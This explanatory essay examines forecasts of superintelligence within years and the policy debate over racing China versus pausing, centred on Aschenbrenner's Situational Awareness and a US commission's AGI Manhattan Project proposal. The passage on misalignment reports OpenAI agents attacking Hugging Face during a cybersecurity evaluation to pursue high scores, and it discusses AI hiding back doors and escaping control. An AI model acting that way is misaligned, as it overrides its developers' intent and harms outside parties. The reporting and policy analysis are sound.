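# From forecasts of superintelligence within years to racing China or slowing down

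## How the argument runs from computing power to superintelligence, and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Since 2024, some researchers and company heads have argued that superintelligence could arrive within years. They point to the growing computing power behind AI systems and to the help those systems now give with AI research. People now also argue about what the forecast means for national policy, especially in the United States.

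People with similar forecasts recommend opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence by the end of the decade and concluded in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must build it before China does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI, now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November 2026 he wrote that the runaway phase of AI progress "will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His group wants the laboratories to stop or slow down. Its ideal is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, according to the update quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Others prefer pacing, which means deliberately keeping frontier AI research below its top speed while existing systems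 stay in use. Still others prefer a halt, an enforced international stop to development that could lead to superintelligence.

### From compute to an intelligence explosion

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or the chips that supply it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the total quantity of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with less calculation. The training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had shrunk by a factor of about 700 by 2026. Estimates of these efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of the system and which parts of the process they count.

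Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training runs grew as fast as the supply of chips and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the product would grow about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner reached his dates by counting such factors of ten. Predicting particular abilities from growth in this product requires extrapolating from how earlier systems improved.

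In the next step of the argument, AI systems become good enough to take over AI research. They don't need to be AGI to do this. Much of the work is coding and experiments with measurable results, and developers have found it easiest to train AI on tasks that a computer can check. The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts such a system, which it calls a "superhuman AI researcher", separately from an AI that could automate all white-collar work.

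Well before full automation, AI can speed up human researchers, but overall progress speeds up less than each researcher does. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace. Better algorithms supply only part of the progress, so algorithmic gains would have to come two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing time for experiments. If the two count equally and only labour gets a boost, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of that boost, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra estimates that sustaining the doubled pace would take perhaps a tenfold boost, and stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

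An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines still, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not. They hold compute and the number of human researchers fixed, and ask how the rate of discovery responds when algorithms improve by 1%. Part of the response is direct: past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. Call that percentage *s*. The rest runs through AI. The better algorithms raise AI capability by *c* per cent, and each extra per cent of capability raises the rate of discovery by *r* per cent. Progress accelerates without further inputs only if

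*s* + *r* × *c* > 1.

Growth fades if the sum is below 1 and continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly 1. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required ever more researchers. With the invented values *s* = 0.4, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows. If AI then becomes more useful in research and *r* rises to 0.9, the sum is 1.12 and progress speeds up by itself.

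The sum can also fall back if AI systems lack the judgment to choose research directions, or if laboratories run short of data or of chips for experiments. The same can happen if gains come mostly in parts of the process with a natural ceiling. Software that already runs at 50% efficiency, for example, can improve only by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date, which is stricter than the usual meaning. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds that such growth would require the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. A forecast of superintelligence within years requires only a strong acceleration that lasts long enough.

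By late 2026 AI was contributing heavily to AI research, but nobody had shown that this feedback loop sustains itself. The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manages tasks of about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR staff considered none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated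 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own pace. Cunningham and colleagues came closest to testing the loop with a rough calculation in September. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-unit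 gain on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they estimated that it raised it by about 9%, a figure that was rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What a date leaves undecided

The AI Futures Project forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That date depends partly on what governments and laboratories decide, so it cannot settle what they should decide. It does rule out some plans. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than the short forecasts allow, or if it has no fallback should progress take longer. Both a crash programme to build superintelligence first and a treaty to prevent its development could pass these tests.

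Choosing between racing and slowing down requires comparing their risks. The following figures are invented for a country slightly ahead of its rival. If it races, it has a 30% risk of losing control of its AI and a 5% risk that an authoritarian power ends up dominant. If it first spends a year on safety, the risk of losing control falls to 15%, but the risk of authoritarian domination rises to 25% because the rival may overtake it. Two people could reach opposite conclusions from these figures, without using the year superintelligence arrives in their calculations. One who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad adds up the risks, gets 35 for racing and 40 for slowing down, and favors racing. One who thinks loss of control is twice as bad gets 65 for racing and 55 for slowing down, and favors slowing down.

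### Five premises on which the cases differ

Much depends on what the first to reach superintelligence would gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder, able to impose its will on all rivals, might be a state, a company or an AI system that has escaped human control. An intelligence explosion could make a small lead decisive. A lead is how far one country or laboratory is ahead of the next, measured in months of progress, and when research runs at ten times its old speed, six months contain five years of progress at the earlier rate. Cotra expects AI systems that emerge from the loop to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI might instead become rapidly better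 at improving algorithms while its wider economic abilities lag, and it is disputed whether a lead in AI research would turn quickly into military superiority. If it would not, being overtaken would do much less harm, and most of the 25% in the example would disappear, along with most of the reason to race.

The case for racing also needs a rival that can and will compete. Its ability to compete depends on chips, researchers, and theft, since anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. Its willingness depends on its aims, which outsiders have to infer. If the rival could not catch up within the year, or did not intend to, the risk of authoritarian domination would stay at 5% whether or not the leader slowed down, and slowing down would be better regardless of how one weighed the two dangers. Leads are also hard to measure because laboratories keep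 their strongest systems to themselves, so a government that compares only public products may misjudge how much time it has. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for example, describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, which at worst could lead to permanent loss of human control. Its probability matters, but so does whether extra time would reduce it, which forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive don't answer. In the example, a year of safety work halves the risk. If it reduced the risk only from 30% to 28%, slowing down would make sense only to someone who thought loss of control more than ten times as bad as authoritarian domination. There is evidence that the problem is real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents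 undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Mother Jones cites the attack as a prominent case of models putting high scores ahead of their designers' wishes. Speed could also make the problem worse, because each faster cycle leaves less time to check a new model before it helps to build the next, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. The evidence that more time would solve the problem is weaker. OpenAI says its researchers' documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, but this measures effort and doesn't show how far the risk fell.

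Authoritarian capture means that an authoritarian government, or a small group at home, uses superintelligence to gain lasting domination. How bad this would be compared with losing control is partly a moral judgment. Superintelligence might protect such a regime from revolt and defeat indefinitely. People who expect that may rank capture close to human extinction, while those who think the regime could still soften or fall will rank it lower. The risk of capture at home complicates the case for racing, because a country can win the race and still lose its freedom to the few people who control the winning system. Suppose concentrating the work in one secret project raised this risk, so that racing carried a 15% chance of capture instead of 5%. With equal weights, the sums would then be 45 for racing and 40 for slowing, and the recommendation would flip to slowing.

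All of this assumes that a country slows down alone. If rivals could verify and enforce an agreement, they could slow down together. In the example, this third option would carry a 15% risk of losing control and a 5% risk of capture, which is better than either of the others. The danger is breakout, when a party to an agreement secretly or suddenly resumes development to get ahead. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect better algorithms, which weaken any limit on chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run under a fixed compute cap can achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. An agreement would have to lower its cap over time or restrict research as well, although a cap that also covered experiments would slow the search for better algorithms.

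METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of the difficulty. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's data at the company's invitation, and they still changed their minds several times about what might limit further progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Inspectors under an agreement could ask a simpler question, such as whether a large training run is under way, but the government they ask might be trying to deceive them.

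## Situational Awareness (2024): the case for a government project

Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness*, the best-known case for racing, that the United States should build superintelligence first, through a government project, and offer China terms once China could see that it was losing. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company fired him in April 2024, by his account for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He published the 165-page essay that June and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

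### Counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which lets him add gains instead of multiplying them. A threefold gain is about half an order of magnitude. Like Cotra, he combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, and he calls the result "effective compute".

Aschenbrenner starts with the trends in AI over the four years between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), and projects them to the end of 2027.

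| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Each of the two trends adds about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they would give only four in four years. His best guess of five therefore assumes the higher figure for compute, which requires a cluster of chips costing more than $100 billion. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of the same quality in about a minute.

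Aschenbrenner expects a further gain from what he calls "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep people from using what a model has already learned. For example, letting a model work through a problem step by step can help as much in mathematics as a tenfold increase in effective compute. On one set of METR's tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in its raw form, 20% as released, and nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software. He expects developers to give models the background knowledge of a new employee, let them work on one problem for the equivalent of months, and teach them to operate a computer. The result would be something like a remote worker whom a company could hire. He puts no single number on these gains, so he counts them separately from the five orders of magnitude.

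He translates the quantities into abilities by comparing models with children. In his comparison, GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size should lead to models that outperform people with doctorates. He admits that these comparisons are "difficult and flawed", and the arithmetic doesn't support them. His main claim is narrower. He considers it "strikingly plausible" that models could take over the jobs of AI researchers and engineers by 2027. Elsewhere he says that AGI by 2027 would automate practically all jobs that people can do remotely, but the rest of his argument depends only on the claim about AI researchers and engineers.

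Aschenbrenner allows for large errors, and the obstacle he discusses most is a shortage of training text. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, while a large crawl of the web contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expects laboratories to find ways for models to learn more from less text, but sees a "very real chance" that progress will stall.

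Aschenbrenner had once spread his forecast for AGI over many decades. He changed his mind because, although no one knows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI requires, the industry was on course to gain about ten in the 2020s. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending for long, so he expects this growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s. On this reasoning, if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may be a long way off, and the case for emergency measures would be considerably weaker.

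### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner discusses the intelligence explosion in the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, and estimates how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run. He assumes tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about a dollar an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves enough for 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

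Aschenbrenner claims that a roughly millionfold increase in labour would make progress only ten times faster, which would fit a decade of algorithmic gains, another five orders of magnitude, into a year. The main obstacle is that the AI researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than the people they replaced. He answers that they would make fewer mistakes, learn more from small experiments and predict many results without running anything. Colleagues agreed with him that avoiding careless errors and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

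Aschenbrenner thought the most compelling objection to this step came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. Bradbury attributed this to their lack of compute. If he was right, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics worked on other problems and didn't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. Both explanations fit the facts, so the comparison doesn't settle how much a shortage of compute would limit progress.

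Aschenbrenner thinks the acceleration would probably sustain itself even as discoveries became harder to find. He reasons that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. A further hundredfold gain would let the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, far more than the tenfold increase needed for another such gain. But this calculation leaves out the enormous growth in laboratories' computing power over the same years. In an explosion driven by software, the supply of chips would hardly grow, so the next hundredfold gain might need many more than ten times the researchers. Aschenbrenner also argues that even if the acceleration faded, such a large one-time increase in research labour could still make algorithms several orders of magnitude more efficient.

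In Aschenbrenner's fast scenario, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In his slower scenario, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and at least ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, about twice the earlier rate, is close to the first stage of the slower scenario.

### What a lead would buy

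Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain why this forecast is a matter of national security. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had better sensors, guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and other technology that put it 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

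In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of technology, the same margin the coalition had. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its soldiers to use them, while a country with superintelligence would at first have only better designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn these designs into millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

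Aschenbrenner thinks a large enough lead in AI would probably defeat even China's nuclear deterrent. He writes that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a lead of even a few months might be decisive, because the first superintelligent systems could disable an enemy's military by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. These are conjectures about technology that nobody has designed, and he doesn't estimate how quickly a rival could develop countermeasures.

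### Why China, and why it would matter

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he saw a clear way for China to compete, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

Chinese manufacturers could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar, though nobody outside China knew how many it could produce. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. American laboratories' better algorithms might give them the equivalent of a cluster 10 or even 100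 times as large, but someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. If spies stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion without inventing anything itself.

Aschenbrenner offers less evidence that China wants to race. He writes that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that the government might be incompetent or might stifle AI out of fear for its own power. He still recommends planning for an all-out Chinese effort, because he expects the advances that alarm the US government to alarm China's as well.

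This caution makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be terrible, and Aschenbrenner believes it could bring permanent dictatorship. Earlier dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could rebel or refuse orders. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with perfectly obedient machines and use surveillance and near-perfect lie detection to identify every dissenter. Aschenbrenner supports freedom and democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants societies to be able to experiment and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent.

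### The healthy lead

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because he takes misalignment seriously. In 2024 developers steered their models largely by training them to produce answers that people rated highly. This method fails when people can't judge the answers. A reviewer who can't understand a million lines of code in a newly invented programming language can't tell whether the code hides a back door. He thinks the problem can be solved, but an intelligence explosion might leave less than a year between systems that people can check and systems that they can't.

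His case for racing therefore allows for slowing down. He thinks the leader may have to delay for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its compute to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could delay that long and still be a year and a half ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same delay would leave it four months behind a rival that kept going, so he expects it would press on regardless of the danger.

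The argument assumes that racing would produce a lead large enough for the United States to give some of it up. If an American crash programme prompted China to start its own, both countries would move faster and the gap might not grow at all. Aschenbrenner himself expects visible American progress to spur Beijing to act. Better security carries less of this risk. He thinks China would match American algorithms mainly by stealing them, so the United States could protect its lead by keeping them secret, without speeding up its research.

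Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty made during the race because the temptation to break it and race ahead would be too great. He would instead offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own development and common safety rules. He models this on the nuclear order, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power backed the bargain. He thinks China would agree because it would know it had lost. But a country about to fall permanently behind also has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still can, as he acknowledges. China would also have to trust the promises of a country that might soon be able to disarm it.

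### The Project

In the fourth chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected scientists and officials to gradually agree on what was happening, and thought a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories might force a decision. One of his precedents is early 2020, when officials went from dismissing the coronavirus to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of national income. Another is the atomic bomb, which Einstein wrote to the president about in 1939, although the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941.

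The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Everyone would answer to one chain of command under the elected government, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the most important officials. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would contribute talent and industry. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

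*Summary of Situational Awareness* takes the government project to mean nationalising AGI research. Aschenbrenner considers that possible but expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the companies that own the data centres. Businesses would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

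Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet he also calls a government project the only sane option. The descriptive claim is that officials will start one, which he predicts from their behaviour in earlier emergencies. His recommendation rests on the alternatives being worse. He argues that private companies can't keep out Chinese intelligence services, that competition would push them to neglect safety, and that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Regulation, he thinks, would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. He isn't confident that the government would do the job well, but he trusts companies less.

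Aschenbrenner also uses the prediction to support the recommendation. If the government is going to step in anyway, the main choice left is when, and he prefers an early start because officials would need a couple of years to prepare. Without that prediction, he would have to show that each problem calls for a merged national project. The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to help protect the laboratories, but it could do that while they remained separate. The need to use part of the lead for safety work is a good reason for American companies to coordinate, but a merger is only one way to do so.

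Concentrating the work in a government project would create its own danger. Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained its power. But in discussing dictatorship, he explains that obedient machines would free a ruler from depending on people who might refuse orders. Such machines would weaken the same restraint in the United States. He concedes that hardly anyone has worked out what checks and balances the project would need.

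### An early attack on the date

Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) criticised it in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal website Lawfare. He thought the essay called for intense scrutiny because of the high stakes Aschenbrenner claimed and because of his investment fund. Most of his objections concern the step from effective compute to ability. He argued that comparing models with schoolchildren hides what models lack, since a high-school student can drive a car and can usually be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief. In his view, language models matched patterns and couldn't reason. GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, while people averaged 84%.

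Kannegieter argued that unhobbling would not solve this, because a model needs good judgment to choose the right intermediate steps and tools. He expected high-quality public training data to run out around 2028 and doubted that computer-generated data could replace it. Experts also never write down much of what they know. Fabricated answers were a particular problem for automated research, because a system that built new work on them would soon become useless.

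Later results have made much of this evidence outdated. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original ARC puzzles. Kannegieter's doubts about placing models and people on a single scale have held up better. METR still found models weaker at work that depends on judgment.

He argued that the right policy would be different if superintelligence arrived later. Even a ten-year delay would leave time for progress on alignment and for governments to build trust. Nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers would then be unnecessary, and might stifle the collaboration needed to make AI safe. He also warned that leaders who believe they are in a struggle for survival can justify almost anything, as American leaders did when fear of communism led them to support coups in Latin America and fight in Vietnam.

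This part of the argument counts only against the urgency behind The Project, not against the claims that a lead would be decisive, that China could compete, and that a dictatorship could become permanent. Anyone who still expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as the AI Futures Project does, would need other reasons to reject Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

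## A congressional commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project, and the evidence on China's aims

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members had approved. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. It advises lawmakers but can't start programmes itself.

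The commission published little evidence that China was in such a race. Since then, several Chinese companies have begun working openly on AI that can improve itself, which makes the claim that China is racing more plausible. The Chinese government's public plans still focus on using AI throughout the economy.

### What the commission asked for

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all kinds of thinking, which would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". Only the second goal would require superintelligence, so Congress couldn't tell from this definition when the project had succeeded.

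To speed up the work, the commission proposed giving the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually approves spending a year at a time, and a longer commitment would make it easier for a company to finance a new data centre. The commission also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to goods that AI developers need. Under federal rules, suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated defense orders and ordinary commercial ones. If a manufacturer had too few transformers for all its customers, the AGI project would get them first.

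This plan is narrower than Aschenbrenner's and is mostly about money and supplies. It includes no budget figure, merger of the laboratories, secure site or plan for keeping AGI under control.

### The evidence in 2024

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter containing the recommendation, supports the broader claim that the Communist Party wants China to lead the world in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and is developing AI for drones, military decisions and psychological warfare. China has carried out large national projects before, including the one that produced its atomic bomb in 1964. The commission cites a newspaper's claim that the country had met or exceeded 86% of the targets in Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced manufacturing.

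All this shows that the Chinese government wants to be strong in AI and can pursue a goal for decades, but not that its goal is AGI. The commission also found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China's success in AI was mixed.

On the day the recommendation came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised it in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article for his newsletter Obsolete. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the nearly 800-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked Helberg for his evidence and got no reply.

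Lovely compared Helberg's claim with the AI plan that China's State Council, its cabinet, published in 2017. The plan's best-known goal is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion at recent exchange rates) for the size of the industry. Lovely considered this an ordinary industrial growth target, because a machine that could do most human work would be worth far more. China may already have reached the target. The state-run Global Times reported in August 2026, in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, that the core industries of what officials call the "intelligent economy" had passed 1 trillion yuan.

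Lovely showed that the commission hadn't made its case in public, but he didn't claim to know that China wasn't racing. The commission may have had evidence it couldn't publish. It received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex, although none of the example briefing topics it listed concerned AI. A government plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later, after ChatGPT's release.

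Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the text, which is worrying in a proposal for a national crash programme. They have little bearing on whether China is racing or how much AGI would matter.

### An industrial contest

Some of the commission's later work presents China's AI effort mainly as an industrial challenge. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission, describes two ways that wide use could strengthen Chinese AI. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge low prices, so more people use and modify the models, which helps developers improve them and attracts still more users. The same cheap models also run in factories, warehouses and robots, where they produce specialised data that American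 companies can't easily obtain.

American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies need to train large models, but do little to reduce China's advantage in factory data. A crash programme to build AGI would also do little about that advantage, unless AGI arrived soon enough to make it unimportant. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 may reasonably ignore China's lead in factory robots, but with a forecast of 2050, the same person might think the commission's Manhattan Project focuses on the wrong competition.

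The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has two chapters on China's technological ambitions, which cover its use of data and its attempt to control the whole chain of AI production, from chips to models. Both subjects would matter to American security even if superintelligence were decades away.

### What the Chinese government is trying to do

A country can compete hard in AI without racing to superintelligence. It may want to sell more software, modernise its army or stop depending on foreign chips, and these aims would make sense even if AI never surpassed people. Racing to superintelligence means devoting chips, money and talent to building it before anyone else, even when other uses of AI would bring quicker benefits.

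Chinese government plans mostly describe the broader competition. In August 2025 the State Council launched its "AI+" initiative, which, according to Luong, made widespread adoption the central principle of China's AI development. The initiative set targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Global Times also measures progress by adoption, reporting that more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI and more than 600 million people use generative AI.

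Translation can make these plans sound more ambitious than they are. Translators render the same Chinese phrase as both "general AI" and "artificial general intelligence". Luong explains that in Chinese documents it refers to AI with broad abilities and doesn't imply that the AI equals human intelligence. A plan for AGI in an English translation may therefore be a plan for a versatile system for factories and offices.

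Chinese officials do use the language of a race. In September 2026, editors at Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, introduced an article on AI and scientific research by describing major powers competing to change how research is done and asking how China could achieve "asymmetric" catching up (*《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革*, 2026). But using AI to speed up chemistry or medicine is different from using it to build better AI. The same month, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine" of a technological revolution and treated it as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

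China's spending doesn't suggest an all-out effort to build superintelligence. Luong cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. Export controls explain part of the difference, because Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want. Luong therefore leaves open whether China prefers to focus on adoption or has adapted to having fewer chips. If it has adapted, its priorities could change as its own chips improve.

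The publication of Chinese model weights is also ambiguous evidence of China's aims. A government that hoped to gain a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't want rivals to download its best systems. But a country that is behind gains users around the world by publishing, and loses little because the leader already has something better. China would have more to lose by publishing once its models caught up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* relays a Reuters report from July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

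The Chinese government's response to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 is stronger evidence of a race. Mythos can find security flaws automatically, and after its release Chinese officials reacted with alarm and pushed companies to match it. In August, Z.ai said it had done so. The government can evidently direct the industry towards a particular American capability within months. But officials were responding to an immediate threat to computer security, and their response doesn't show that they were trying to build superintelligence.

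### Companies that want AI to train itself

Chinese AI companies have more ambitious aims than the government's plans suggest. Several, including Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), say their goal is AGI. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI that improves itself. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang considers self-improving AI a critical route to AGI but also sees new risks for human oversight. Mint adds that Tang promised billions of dollars for research into how AI systems make decisions.

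Z.ai has committed money to the plan. In September it said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That is about $3 billion at most for both purposes, a serious commitment for one company but small compared with American spending on data centres.

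The plan in CNA's headline comes from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. They describe five stages of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. At first, an AI carries out improvements that engineers designed. It then starts to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. The improvements have to last beyond a single task and pass to the next system, so a chatbot correcting its own answer doesn't count.

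The final stage would create the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The researchers give no date for it and expect faster progress in software than in robotics or scientific discovery. They also call for tests to confirm that each update is safe and beneficial before anyone uses it.

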